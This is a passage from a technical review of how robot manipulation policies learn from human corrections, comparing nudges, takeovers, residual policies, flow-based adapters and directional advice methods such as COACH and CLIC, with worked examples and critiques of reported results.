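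Restarting from the measured position should still drop the contact force, and Johannsmeier and Narang offer no guarantee about worst-case forces, so their design probably removes only part of the disturbance. They also didn't test nudges. Still, Xu and colleagues might have collected better takeover data on a system like this. Their result is most convincing for tasks in which the robot is already pressing on something when the operator steps in, and less so for corrections in free space, where there is no contact force to lose.

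### Nudging a robot hand

A handle suits an arm that carries one tool, but the operator can't use it to correct five fingers separately. *Hand-in-the-Loop*, by Li, Huang and colleagues, instead uses gloves and virtual-reality trackers to correct a robot with two seven-joint arms and two 21-joint hands. The operator presses a foot pedal to start a correction.

From then on, the robot's fingers follow only the changes in the operator's hand, through the relative mapping described earlier. At every step, the software searches for robot joint angles that reproduce those changes. If the operator's index fingertip has moved 1 cm towards the thumb, the robot's fingertip makes the same movement, scaled to its size, from wherever it was. The search also favours a firm pinch when the operator's thumb and finger come close together, keeps the robot's fingers from colliding, and penalises abrupt changes.

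For the fingers, this is close to a smooth takeover, because the search uses the robot's pose at the pedal press as its reference, not the policy's later finger commands. A separate weight sets how much authority the human has. The arm gets a true nudge. The software measures the velocity of the operator's wrist over the last 0.04 seconds, smooths it, converts it into a small displacement, and adds that to the position the policy commands. When the wrist stops, the added displacement fades to zero.

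In Xu and colleagues' system, the operator can hold an offset by continuing to push. With the wrist method, the offset lasts only while the wrist moves, so a correction persists only if the policy's next commands start from the arm's new position. However, offsets don't build up by accident, and the operator doesn't have to return the hand to a neutral position.

The best-known result from this work is a smaller jump in the hand's joint commands at handover. In a task with a bread clip, the command jumped by 0.0438 on average when control switched directly to the operator's hand pose, but by only 0.000068 with relative mapping, a reduction of 99.8%. Relative mapping should produce almost no jump by design, so this result mainly confirms that the software works as intended. A simpler relative method, which adds changes in joint commands without the search, already removed about 86% of the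 jump.

Whether the robot kept its grip is better evidence. Two operators switched in and out of control three times per trial while the robot held a drill or a clip, giving 30 handovers per method for each object. Direct switching often made the robot drop the object or let go of the drill's trigger, while with relative mapping it kept its grip almost every time.

Direct switching is a weak baseline, however. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) describes a more careful takeover. An interface shows the operator's pose beside the robot's so that the operator can align them first. The finger commands then shift gradually from the robot's to the operator's over two seconds. The operator can also return the robot to where it was up to five seconds earlier, so that the correction starts before the error has grown. Li, Huang and colleagues did not compare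 their method with a gradual switch of this kind.

Once in control, operators took an average of 42.8 seconds to pick up and place small parts with relative mapping, compared with 52.9 seconds with ordinary teleoperation. Over ten trials, they had to retry once with relative mapping and eight times with ordinary teleoperation. Most of the time saved came from one of the two operators, whose average fell from 61.9 seconds to 45.6. Ordinary teleoperation worked better for the drill. Operators picked it up and pressed its trigger in all 10 trials, compared with 8 of 10 with relative mapping.

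### An hour of each kind of data

Li, Huang and colleagues then compared nudges with takeovers as training data. They started from a vision-language-action model that they had fine-tuned on 20 hours of teleoperated demonstrations of three long tasks: unscrewing an assembly with an electric drill, unscrewing one by hand, and sorting parts. They continued training this model on the old data plus one hour of either new demonstrations, episodes with full takeovers, or episodes in "copilot" mode, in which the operator nudges the robot. A fourth policy continued training on the old data alone. All four policies had the same training schedule, and the three with new data mixed it with the old in the same ratio. The researchers scored each policy by the average share of subgoals it completed over ten rollouts per task.

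Both kinds of correction data led to higher average scores than teleoperated demonstrations did, and the team reports an average advantage of 19%. Copilot data "generally" gave the strongest policies, which suggests that it was not best in every comparison. The team gives no figure in the text for its lead over takeover data, and the individual scores appear only in a chart. With ten rollouts, partial credit for unfinished subgoals and one trained policy per kind of data, small differences between the bars mean little.

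The team also recorded whole episodes for both copilot and takeover data, including the stretches in which the policy ran alone. It matched the recordings by length, not by the amount of human correction, so the copilot episodes may have contained more or less correction than the takeover episodes.

Li, Huang and colleagues explain copilot's advantage much as Xu and colleagues explain their own result, saying that the policy stays in control and so the data stay close to what it does by itself. They don't report measuring how close. Still, two groups with very different robots and learning methods have found that nudges worked better than takeovers when the rest of the training was the same, though the size of the advantage is clear only for book flipping.

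### Taking over one finger

Physical contact can also work on a robot hand, if the operator corrects a few fingers at a time. *ReDex* (Li, Tabatabaee et al., 2026) began with policies trained in simulation to make a five-fingered hand flip a box or a phone within its grasp or turn a screwdriver. On the real hand, the fingers still moved together well, but one might let go at the wrong moment or press too lightly. The operator selects the fingers that need correcting on a keyboard, the controller softens their joints, and the operator moves them by hand while the policy drives the others.

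Softening the joints was not enough, because a soft joint still pulls like a spring towards the policy's latest target, which may be what the operator is trying to correct. The team therefore also replaced each selected joint's target with its measured position, so that the joint no longer pulls against the operator. In effect, the operator takes over the thumb and leaves the rest of the hand to the policy. The policy still receives the positions of all the joints, so moving the thumb can change its commands to the other fingers.

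This division saved the operator a lot of work on the box. Getting 30 usable episodes took 2.4 minutes of guiding the thumb, compared with 13.2 minutes when the operator guided both the thumb and index finger by hand through the entire flip. Neither figure includes failed attempts, resets or time spent checking that the recorded motions worked. The saving depends on the task. With the three screwdrivers, the operator was guiding at least one finger for 39% to 84% of the recorded time.

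New policies trained on the corrected episodes flipped the two objects in 43 of 50 trials, compared with 7 of 50 for the simulation-trained policy. Li, Tabatabaee and colleagues did not train a policy on full takeovers of the hand, so the result shows that partial corrections can improve a policy but not that they work better than takeovers.

### Small offsets from a distance

The earlier *VITAL* (Kasaei and Kasaei, 2024) combined small offsets with the option of a full takeover. It tracked an operator's wrists with a depth camera and added a scaled-down copy of their movement to the wrists of a two-armed robot. The scale was below 0.1, so a hand movement of 5 cm shifted the robot by less than 5 mm. When the error was too large to correct this way, the operator switched to full teleoperation, and the robot followed the operator's wrists directly.

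The experiment was more limited than the design. Kasaei and Kasaei recorded five failures per task on the real robot, replayed them, and had a person correct the motion. After checking that the corrected motions worked, they generated variations of them and fine-tuned the policy. The success rate rose from 92% to 95% at collecting bottles, from 84% to 89% at stacking cans, and from 78% to 86% at hammering.

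The starting rates match those from *VITAL*'s simulated tests, which used 100 trials per task. With samples of that size, none of the three gains is clearly more than chance. The training data also mixed offsets with full teleoperation, so the gains can't be credited to either. The policy planned each movement from its start and end points without looking at the scene on the way, so it could not have adjusted its plan to a nudge partway through. *VITAL* is an early example of the two-level interface, but it provides little evidence that nudges make better data.

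Singh and colleagues also nudge from a distance, using a SpaceMouse. This keeps the operator's hands out of the robot's workspace, but the operator can't feel how hard the arm is pressing. Their three tasks were stacking trays, fitting a marker into a narrow groove, and stacking cups. In all three, the base policy got the arm to the right place and then made small but important errors.

Their recordings support the idea that operators need to specify very little when they nudge a robot. The arm has seven joints, but in each task two or three fixed combinations of joint movements, applied in varying amounts, accounted for at least 96% of the total squared size of the corrections.

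### Where adding to the policy fails

Nudges work best in situations like these, where the policy's plan is right and the robot misses by a little. If the robot is reaching for the wrong cup, 20 cm from the right one, the operator would have to push Xu and colleagues' handle with a force of 200 newtons, about the weight of a 20 kg load, for as long as the policy kept steering towards the wrong cup. With Kasaei and Kasaei's scaling, the operator would have to move their hand more than two metres.

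A softer spring would make large nudges like the one for the cup practical, but it would make contact work less precise. At 100 newtons per metre, moving the arm the same 20 cm would take only 20 newtons. But an ordinary contact force of 5 newtons would then push the arm 5 cm off its path, compared with 5 mm at the original stiffness.

No stiffness setting helps when the policy has the wrong goal, such as repeating a step it has already completed. The operator can hold the arm back, but the policy's next plan may have the same goal. For their kind of learner, Xu and colleagues recommend waiting to collect corrections through nudges until the base policy succeeds in at least 10% to 20% of trials.

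A policy with only a small error can also undo a nudge. Suppose a shifted camera makes every new plan aim 4 mm to the left of the slot. An operator pushing on the handle has to keep pushing with 4 newtons all the way down. With the wrist method in *Hand-in-the-Loop*, the arm drifts back to the left whenever the operator's wrist stops moving.

Timing errors are another problem. A gripper that closes too soon has to be delayed, and changing the arm's position can't do that. In Singh and colleagues' system, only the base policy controls the gripper, so the operator can't hold it open.

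A nudge that is too large can also disrupt what the policy was doing well. In Li, Tabatabaee and colleagues' work, an operator who moved the thumb too far while the hand was turning a screwdriver could make the other fingers lose coordination with it. The frames that followed, which the system would otherwise have kept as examples of good behaviour, were then unfit for training. Even when the operator can also take over fully, as in *Hand-in-the-Loop* and *VITAL*, they have to judge while the robot is moving whether the policy is slightly off or headed for the wrong place altogether.

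## Learning a correction on top of a frozen policy

An operator who nudges a robot changes a small part of its behaviour and leaves the rest alone. A residual policy does the same after the operator has gone. The robot executes p + r, where p is the frozen base policy's command and r is the residual policy's output.

This second network can be small, so it trains quickly on little data. Training it doesn't require the original demonstrations, which the developers of a large policy may never have released, and it leaves the base policy's weights unchanged. The robot can still get worse, because r can also spoil commands that were already good.

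### What the second network learns to predict

The correction network learns by ordinary supervised learning. Its inputs are camera images and joint positions, and in some systems also the action the frozen policy proposes. Its target is the executed action minus the proposed one. Where nobody corrected the robot, it executed the proposed action, so the target is zero.

In the slot example, a nudge of 1 mm to the right gives a target of 1 mm right. A takeover also stops the base policy's 2 mm descent, so its target is 1 mm right and 2 mm up. The residual policy then has to learn to cancel the descent as well as fix the alignment. If the base policy later descends at only 1 mm per step, the same correction will lift the card instead of holding it level.

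To get a target from a takeover, Yuan and colleagues keep the base policy running in the background while the operator drives the arm with a SpaceMouse, and subtract its commands from the operator's at every step. (With action chunks, those commands may rest on an old observation, which makes the targets less exact.)

The team also trains a gate, a separate classifier that predicts whether an operator would be intervening. The robot adds r only when the gate predicts an intervention. As a further safeguard, the system samples ten candidate action sequences, five with the residual policy and five without, and a vision-language model chooses among them by their predicted outcomes. In 20 trials of putting a cup in a bin after an ambiguous instruction, success rose from 65% to 80% when the team added the residual policy. That is three more successes, partly due to the selection step. Without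 that step, a residual policy trained on ordinary HG-DAgger takeovers raised the base policy's success from 35% to 55% in the same setting.

### The early case for leaving the base policy alone

*TRANSIC* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an influential early system, trained its base policies in simulation to perform four steps of assembling a small table: pushing the tabletop into a corner, grasping a leg, inserting it and screwing it in. On the real robot arm, these policies succeeded in only about 35% of trials on average, because real cameras, motors and friction differ from simulated ones.

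An operator then watched each step and took over with a SpaceMouse when necessary, about 20% of the time. In the published algorithm, the robot carries out the policy's step first, and the operator moves it from there. The target is the joint positions after the operator's move minus those before it, so it contains only what the operator added to the policy's step, even though the operator had full control.

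A gate decided when to apply the residual policy's correction. The team trained the gate after the residual policy, with everything else frozen, because training both at once gave worse corrections. The gate did almost as well as a person deciding when to switch the correction on.

The combined policy succeeded in 81% of trials on average, with 20 trials per task. The team's version of HG-DAgger reached 43% with the same kind of data. The gap was smallest on insertion, at 45% against 35%. On grasping, HG-DAgger cut the success rate from 60% to 30%, while the residual method raised it to 95%. Jiang, Wang and colleagues conclude that updating the whole policy erased part of what it had learned in simulation. Unlike the original, their HG-DAgger gave the corrections extra weight in training, which may have caused some of that forgetting.

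### A small, fast network with a sense of force

Xu and colleagues' learner adds speed and contact force to the same basic design. The base policy plans once a second, while the residual policy runs 50 times a second and predicts corrections for the next tenth of a second, so it can respond to a contact well before the base policy plans again. It reuses the base policy's frozen image encoder, so only about 2 MB of weights need training.

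The network takes recent force readings as an extra input. It outputs fifteen numbers. Nine describe the change in the tool's pose, and six give the forces and torques expected from contact. The compliant controller from the nudging system receives both sets, which lets the robot reproduce a push that the operator supplied by hand, even though the base policy has no information about force.

People correct a robot at only a few moments in a task, and a network that learns from those moments alone may produce wild corrections elsewhere. For book flipping, the team added the uncorrected frames to the training data with a target correction of zero. For the belt, the operator held the handle throughout 15 of the 50 episodes and marked all of that time as correction, even when barely pushing. The team found that zero targets worked better when the base policy was fairly reliable, and continuous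 marking worked better when it was not.

With nudge data, this learner produced the 100% and 70% success rates reported earlier. Fine-tuning the base policy lowered the success rate by an average of 30 percentage points on the book task and 15 on the belt task across the three kinds of correction data. The fine-tuned policies moved noisily and soon reached situations they couldn't handle. The retrained policies moved steadily, but their success rate on the book task barely changed, probably because the 150 old demonstrations outweighed the 50 new episodes.

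However, only the residual policy had access to force, so the comparison with retraining and fine-tuning partly reflects that difference. When the team removed force from its inputs and outputs, the residual policy got through the earlier stages of book flipping in 70% of trials, but the books ended up standing in only 35%, slightly below the base policy's 40%. The version with force pushed harder at the end and never failed.

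Two further experiments on book flipping concerned the training schedule. In one, the team trained the residual policy on 20 episodes, then updated it three times, each after ten more episodes. The operator had to make larger and larger corrections, and the final policy failed every trial because it inserted the fingers too high. Training once on 50 episodes, all collected with the base policy alone, gave the 100% result with the same amount of data and training. Each update probably overwrote part of what the network had learned from earlier episodes.

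The other experiment varied which frames the network saw most often. Sampling frames four times as densely just after a correction began gave the best policy. Extending the extra sampling to the period just before the correction made the policy worse. In those earlier frames the robot is already going wrong but the operator hasn't reacted yet, so the target correction is zero and the network learns to make no correction when one is needed.

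### Should the network see the base policy's command?

Guo and colleagues argue that giving the network p as an input ruins residual learning from takeovers. Their proof is short. The target is h − p, so the network's error is

r − (h − p) = (p + r) − h

Minimizing this error is the same as training the sum, p + r, to copy the operator. A network that receives p can subtract it exactly and add its own guess of the operator's action, h. If it does, the base policy no longer affects the output, and the new network acts as a complete policy trained on only a handful of takeovers, in situations where a much larger network has failed.

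The algebra, however, holds whether or not the network receives p as an input. If the base policy always gives the same command for the same images and joint positions, a powerful enough network could compute p from those and cancel it too. Hiding p only makes this shortcut harder for a small network. It also causes a problem when the base policy starts from random noise, because the right correction may depend on which command the policy produced. If the policy sometimes aims 4 mm left of the slot and sometimes 4 mm right of it, a network given only the scene can't determine which way to correct.

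The experimental results are mixed, as this reasoning would suggest. In a simulated task of placing a soft pad on a target, the base policy succeeded 57.5% of the time. Adding Guo and colleagues' residual policy, which receives only the size of the base policy's step, raised success to 95.0%. When the network also received the base policy's command, success fell to 40.0%, and the gripper often hovered over the target until time ran out. Xu and colleagues found a similar effect on the belt task, with 25% success when the network received p and 70% when it didn't. On the book task, however, success was higher with p (100%) than without it (75%). Their headline results use the better version for each task, which makes the method look a little better than it is.

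Guo and colleagues also changed the training targets. Operators slow down for fine adjustments, and a network that copies their commands learns to be slow too. The targets therefore follow the operator's path at the base policy's speed. If the base policy commands 2 mm per step and the operator moves 0.5 mm per step, the target leads to the point 2 mm further along the operator's path. Without this adjustment, success on the pad task fell from 95.0% to 77.5%.

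The residual policy learns while the robot works, updating after each episode that includes a takeover. Most of each training batch comes from the full store of earlier samples, which guards against the forgetting that probably spoiled Xu and colleagues' frequent updates. When nobody intervenes, the training target is the network's own output instead of zero, and a penalty on large corrections gradually pulls that output towards zero.

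A real arm had to insert three kinds of plug into a power strip. The base policy, trained on five hours of demonstrations, succeeded in 3 of 30 trials. Training the residual policy on two hours of takeovers raised this to 16. Adding two hours of takeovers to the demonstrations and retraining the whole policy raised it to 6. The difference between the two methods is unlikely to be due to chance, although each figure comes from one training run.

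### A residual policy that did worse than no correction

Ai and colleagues found the opposite when they compared ways of learning from corrections in their two simulated tasks. They started each method from the same base policy and collected a separate set of 100 correction episodes for each.

| Training | Open fridge, pick up radio | Put strawberries in a bowl |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base policy | 39.6% | 53.2% |
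| Residual policy, one batch of 100 | 21.6% | 45.2% |
| Residual policy, first round | 16.0% | 49.2% |
| Residual policy, fourth round | 19.6% | 46.8% |
| HG-DAgger, one batch of 100 | 80.0% | 89.2% |
| HG-DAgger, fourth round | 90.0% | 92.8% |

Robots did worse with the residual policy than with the base policy alone in every round of both tasks. The final drop on the strawberry task is small enough to be chance, but on the fridge task the residual policy halved the success rate, while HG-DAgger more than doubled it.

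Two other ways of retraining also gave uneven results. One copied every recorded frame, including the policy's own mistakes, and reached 88.0% on the fridge task but only 10.8% on the strawberries. The other took half of its training samples from takeover frames and split the rest between demonstrations and the policy's own successes and failures. It reached 71.6% on the fridge task and 78.8% on the strawberries.

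Inexperience with residual learning is an unlikely explanation, since several people worked on both *TRANSIC* and this study. The design partly follows *TRANSIC*. One network takes the images, the joint positions and the base policy's planned chunk of actions, and outputs a correction for each step of the chunk. The target correction is zero for demonstrations and uncorrected frames. The team excluded the frames just before each takeover and sampled the first moments of each correction more often, in line with Xu and colleagues' findings.

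### Why the results conflict

The studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Corrections | Network sees p? | What limits r elsewhere | Success before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jiang, Wang and colleagues | Takeovers | Yes | Gate | About 35% to 81% |
| Xu and colleagues, books | Nudges | Yes | Zero targets | 40% to 100% |
| Xu and colleagues, belt | Nudges | No | Fully marked episodes | 20% to 70% |
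| Yuan and colleagues, cup | Takeovers | Yes | Gate and selection | 65% to 80% |
| Guo and colleagues, plugs | Takeovers | No | Penalty on size | 10% to 53% |
| Ai and colleagues, fridge | Scripted takeovers | Yes | Zero targets and penalty | 39.6% to 19.6% |
| Ai and colleagues, strawberries | Scripted takeovers | Yes | Zero targets and penalty | 53.2% to 46.8% |

Takeover data can't be the whole explanation, because three of the successful studies used takeovers. Xu and colleagues' force-sensing learner also improved on the base policy with takeover data, though by much less than with nudges. Force sensing mattered a lot for pushing books upright, but *TRANSIC* and the plug experiment had large gains without it.

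Repeated rounds are also unlikely to be the cause, because the residual policy trained on a single batch of data, collected entirely with the base policy, did badly too. In the four-round version, Ai and colleagues trained a new network from scratch on all the data after each round, which avoids the overwriting that frequent updates can cause.

The scripted corrections are harder to rule out. HG-DAgger learned well from corrections by the same motion planner, so they were clearly good examples of how to do the task, but they may have been poor examples of what to add to a policy. The planner computes its own motion to a point above the strawberry, then down, then up again, at its own speed. The target at each step is the difference between the planner's complete motion and the policy's, which can be large and change quickly. Ai and colleagues suggest that large residuals were the difficulty,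 but they did not test this learner with human corrections.

Large targets may explain why a residual policy would fail to help, but they are a weaker explanation for why it did harm. A network that always output zero would have matched the base policy. Success fell by half, so the corrections must have spoiled attempts that would otherwise have worked.

Three features of the design could have caused this. First, the correction was always on, with no gate. Second, the network took the base policy's command as an input, which also pushed success below the starting level in Guo and colleagues' simulation. Third, and less discussed, the network predicted a complete "open" or "close" command for the gripper, not a change to the policy's command. A small network trained on limited data therefore apparently had to time every grasp, including those the base policy already did well. In *TRANSIC*,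 by contrast, the network could only reverse the policy's gripper command, and only when the gate was open.

The gripper is perhaps the best of these explanations, because both tasks consist largely of grasping, but it is untested. The team could test it without collecting new data by evaluating the same residual policies with the base policy controlling the gripper. If success recovered to the base level, the team would still need to explain why the arm corrections didn't help.

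The results also conflict on retraining, which worked well for Ai and colleagues but poorly for Xu and colleagues. The amount of data may be one reason. Ai and colleagues used 100 correction episodes alongside 75 or 100 demonstrations, while Xu and colleagues used 50 alongside 150. The tasks may be another reason, because retraining can teach a policy to reach for the right place, but it can't teach a policy with no force input or output how hard to press a book against a shelf.

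### Editing how the policy generates an action

*FlowCorrect* (Welte, Shi and colleagues, 2026) builds the correction into the process by which a policy produces its actions, instead of adding a separate number at the end. The base policy uses flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. It starts with random numbers and turns them into planned actions step by step. At each step, the network outputs a velocity that specifies how to change the numbers.

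The operator nudges the robot with a virtual-reality controller, and the system logs the corrected action together with the random numbers the policy had started from. During training, it replays the process from those same numbers. At each step it computes the velocity needed to arrive at the corrected action on time:

(corrected action − current value) / remaining time

Suppose the process takes four steps of 0.25 each, the current value is 0, the base policy would end at 10 mm, and the operator wanted 14 mm. The first target velocity is 14. If the network still outputs 10, the value moves to 2.5, and the next target is (14 − 2.5) / 0.75, or about 15.3. Training moves the network's outputs towards these targets and gives the later steps more weight because they have the most influence on the result.

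The original weights stay frozen. The edit is in an adapter with about 10,000 trainable parameters, attached to the network's final layers, and a gate learns from the recorded corrections when to switch it on. Because the adapter takes the partly formed action as input, it can in principle apply different corrections to a plan that goes left and one that goes right.

Welte and colleagues tested this on picking up a cube, pouring, turning a cup upright and inserting a part. They trained each base policy on only eight demonstrations, then chose four starting conditions per task in which it nearly always failed, and recorded ten corrected runs for each condition. They also recorded five successful runs without corrections to help preserve the policy's existing behaviour. They then tested whether the robot could repeat the corrections in the same starting conditions. Success across all tasks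 rose from 4 of 160 trials to 134. Retraining the base policy on the same corrected and successful runs raised it to 147.

To test whether the rest of the behaviour survived, each policy ran from a grid of 30 starting positions per task, most of them uncorrected. The base policy succeeded about 50% of the time, compared with 65% with the adapter and 57.5% after retraining. The percentages fit one trial per position, so the adapter's lead over retraining is nine trials in 120 and could be chance. The gate seems to matter, since the adapter's success rate fell to 54% without it. Retraining was more fragile, and its success rate fell to 37% without the successful runs in the data. Training the adapter took 30 minutes and 4.4 GB of graphics memory, compared with 53 minutes and 19.2 GB for retraining.

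Two failures show the limits of such a small edit. In the cube task, two of the chosen positions were close together but needed corrections in different directions. The adapter learned one correction and applied it at both, so the robot succeeded in only 3 of 10 trials at one of them. In the pouring task, the operator's corrections for a shorter cup only raised success from 0 to 2 in 10 trials. Retraining solved both cases completely.

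### Storing the correction in the policy's input

The action a flow or diffusion policy produces depends on the random numbers it starts from. A small network could therefore learn to choose starting numbers that lead to the action the operator wanted, without changing any of the policy's weights. *FlowDAgger* (2026) takes up this idea. Guo and colleagues describe it as adapting generative policies in latent space, meaning through their internal representation rather than the final action.

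Choosing the starting numbers keeps the robot's actions close to those the base policy could have produced by chance, which should make the motion natural. But actions that the policy would almost never produce require starting numbers that it would almost never draw, and its output for those is unreliable. The method is therefore better suited to a policy that sometimes gets the insertion right than to one that always aims 4 mm to the left.

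Some models accept corrections only as text. Guo and colleagues controlled simulated robots with GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model whose weights they couldn't change. After each takeover, their software added the model's chosen target to the next prompt, along with the positions where the operator took over and handed back control. The success rate rose from 94.8% to 99.6% for putting a mug in a microwave, and from 0% to 50% for attaching a camera to a tripod. Two or three takeovers were often enough to stop a type of failure from recurring. But the model sets only occasional target positions, so this method can't teach it the continuous small adjustments that a tight insertion needs.

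## Advice that gives only a direction

An operator who sees that a gripper is too far left may not know whether the right command is 1 mm per step or 3 mm, and may not be able to steer the arm well enough to demonstrate it. With directional advice, the operator gives only the direction of the correction, and the learning algorithm determines its size.

### COACH, one key press at a time

Celemin and Ruiz-del-Solar introduced the standard algorithm for directional advice, COACH (Corrective Advice Communicated by Humans), in 2015. A person watches the robot and presses a key when a command looks wrong. For each dimension of the action, the advice h is +1 for "more", −1 for "less" or 0 for no advice, so h here is only a sign, not a complete command. The algorithm treats h·e as the error in the policy's command, where e is an error size the designer sets in advance.

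The key press changes the policy rather than moving the robot directly, so the robot moves differently only when the changed policy issues its next command.

COACH also has to choose how large a step to take. As Wout, Scholten and colleagues (2019) explain in *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback*, it keeps a second function, H, which predicts the person's advice in each situation. H approaches +1 or −1 if the person keeps pressing the same key, and stays near 0 if they alternate. The step size is the magnitude of H plus a small constant, which keeps learning from stopping. This assumes that steady advice in one direction means the command is still far off, while alternating advice means it is nearly right.

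Suppose the gripper is to the left of the slot, the policy commands no sideways motion, and e is 1 mm. H starts at 0 and moves 30% of the way towards each new signal, and the constant is 0.1. When the operator presses "right", H rises to 0.3. The step size is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, so the sideways command rises by 0.4 × 1 mm. Three more presses in the same situation continue the sequence:

| Advice | H | Step size | New sideways command |
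| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 mm |
| Right | 0.51 | 0.61 | 1.01 mm |
| Right | 0.66 | 0.76 | 1.77 mm |
| Left | 0.16 | 0.26 | 1.51 mm |

The first reversal cuts the step size by two thirds, so the operator can now make finer adjustments.

In the original algorithm, the policy and H are both weighted sums of features, each active in a particular range of situations. An update changes the weights of the active features, so advice given 10 mm above the slot also shifts the command at 9 mm.

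Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, which MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues published in 2017, is a different algorithm also called COACH. In it, the person gives evaluative feedback, judging whether the agent's behaviour was good or bad. From a verdict of "bad", the learner can tell that it should do something else but not which way to change. Researchers have extended both algorithms to deep networks under the name Deep COACH.

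### Learning from camera images

Hand-designed features are impractical for camera images, so Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2018) used a neural network as the policy in *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks*. Their method, Deep COACH, replaces H with a memory of past advice. It turns each key press into a training example that pairs the situation with a target action, which is the old action plus h·e. The network trains on each new example immediately and on samples from the memory every ten steps.

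They tested the memory on a driving game with a simulated teacher, a finished policy that compared its own command with the learner's and sent the learner the sign of the difference. A learner with the memory did better with 20% of the advice wrong than a learner without it did with perfect advice. But the simulated teacher gave advice very often. At the start it advised on 60% of the game's steps, or about 12 times a second, a rate a person could match only by holding a key down. The finished policy had also been trained with Deep COACH, so the learner never had to imitate anything that such a network couldn't represent.

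Ten people also taught the network after practicing for about five minutes. They used four arrow keys to control steering, acceleration and braking. The keys had some knowledge of driving built in, so pressing "left" also reduced the acceleration. One experienced teacher trained a network for about 75 minutes, and it averaged 903 points over 20 evaluations. The game counts as solved at 900.

This version needed a recording session before teaching began, to collect images for training an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers from which it can reconstruct the original. In *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces*, Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2019) trained the autoencoder during the teaching instead. Ten people taught both versions in 20-minute sessions. With the new version, they needed about 45% less time to reach the same scores in the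 driving game, and over 80% less on a simulated wheeled robot. Almost all of the time saved came from skipping the recording session, since the two versions learned at nearly the same rate once teaching began.

A reinforcement learning agent made no progress in the same 20 minutes. It had only a reward to learn from, so the comparison mainly shows how much information the advice adds. On real hardware, an experienced teacher trained the wheeled robot to drive well in six minutes, and a three-joint arm learned to push or reach for an object within 20 minutes. The team didn't test any other method on these robots.

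### Larger steps where the learner is unsure

Wout and colleagues kept a version of H but replaced the hand-designed features with Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process predicts a value from nearby examples and estimates how uncertain the prediction is, with uncertainty growing as the examples get farther away. The algorithm adds the policy's uncertainty to the uncertainty about the person's advice, and uses the sum, plus a constant, as its step size. The first advice in an unfamiliar situation therefore causes a large change, and later advice refines it.

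With a simulated teacher that gave advice on 5% of steps, this method balanced a pole on a cart better than COACH, whether 0%, 10% or 20% of the advice was wrong. On a pendulum task it learned faster than COACH but ended up performing about as well. The new method also did well at landing a simulated spacecraft, which COACH never learned to do because designing features by hand for so many inputs wasn't feasible.

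The advantage mostly disappeared when four people did the teaching. Over eight recorded runs per task, the differences on the pendulum and the cart were not significant. Wout and colleagues suggest that people notice when a correction has had too little effect and repeat it, which their simulated teacher didn't do. If so, simulated tests exaggerate the value of a clever step size. Having the learner request advice where it was most uncertain sped up learning considerably, but the team tried this only with the simulated teacher.

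### Why old advice misleads

The target "old action plus h·e" was only one step better than the policy's action at the time, not the correct action itself. Once the policy has moved past that point, training on the old target pulls it back, even though the person's advice was correct. For example, if the policy has correctly learned to move 1.5 mm to the right, training on a stored target of 1 mm would shorten the movement. Takeover data don't have this problem, because a good command from the operator stays good however the policy changes.

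One remedy is to discard old corrections. Deep COACH keeps only a limited number of recent ones (200 or 1,000 in the 2018 experiments). Wout and colleagues' method deletes the most similar stored action when new advice arrives in a familiar situation. Both approaches have drawbacks. A short memory, for example, also loses advice about situations the robot hasn't met recently, so the operator may have to repeat it.

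### Advice as a set of acceptable actions

Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues interpret the same kind of advice differently. In their method, CLIC, "further right" rules out the old action and allows a set of others. The simplest set contains every action closer to the target than to the old action.

Suppose the policy commands no sideways motion, the preset size e is 1 mm, and the operator advises "right". The set then contains every command of at least 0.5 mm to the right. Later the policy commands 2 mm to the right and the operator advises "left", which gives a second set containing every command up to 1.5 mm. Commands from 0.5 to 1.5 mm are in both sets, so if the policy has settled on 1.2 mm, neither piece of advice changes it. But if the best command were 0.3 mm, the first set would wrongly exclude it, so a smaller e is safer.

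When an action has several dimensions, a set like this is too permissive, because "further right" would allow any amount of up or down. CLIC therefore narrows the set to a cone that opens in the advised direction. A wide cone tolerates imprecise advice, but the robot learns less from it. In a simulated task of fitting a square nut onto a peg, the team tested advice that pointed 45° away from the correct direction. Success fell if the cone was narrower than 90°, because the cone could miss the best action. With accurate advice, success fell if the cone was wider than 120°.

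CLIC doesn't compute where the sets overlap. It trains the policy to put more probability on actions inside each set while staying close to its current behaviour. Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues prove that, for one situation with a single connected range of good actions, the overlap eventually contains only good actions if three conditions hold:

- The policy always has some chance of trying the actions that remain.
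- The teacher has some chance of correcting any bad action.
- Every set includes at least one good action.

A robot is rarely in exactly the same situation twice, so in practice the method also depends on the network generalizing what it learns to similar situations.

The team compared the methods on four simulated tasks, with a scripted teacher that gave the exact direction from the learner's action to the expert's. The success rates are averages over three runs:

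| Task | CLIC | CLIC with a simple policy | Deep COACH | Diffusion policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Push a T-shaped block to a target | 85.3% | 73.3% | 52.0% | 6.0% |
| Fit a square nut onto a peg | 94.0% | 6.5% | 24.3% | 0% |
| Put a can in a bin | 98.3% | 89.0% | 69.3% | 0% |
| Lift an object with two arms | 95.5% | 92.0% | 11.5% | 0% |
| Average | 93.3% | 65.2% | 39.3% | 1.5% |

The diffusion policy fit every "old action plus e" as an exact target, and it almost never succeeded. An expressive network can fit its targets very closely, which is a mistake when the targets are outdated.

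The 54-point gap between CLIC and Deep COACH overstates the benefit of using sets, because the policies also differ. CLIC's network scores every possible action and can represent several good options at once, while Deep COACH's outputs a single action. The version of CLIC with a simple policy is a closer comparison because it also outputs one action. It beat Deep COACH on three tasks but did worse on the nut task. Sets probably help, but the more expressive policy seems to have been essential too on the nut task.

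A person used directional advice to teach a real robot arm to catch a moving ball, a task too fast for the team to demonstrate with their equipment. The operator could advise on the arm and the gripper separately, without having to judge both at once. By the end of training, the robot caught the ball on the first attempt 40% of the time and always within two attempts. The team had no competing method for this task, so the result shows only that directional advice can work where takeover is impractical.

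### Sets for diffusion policies

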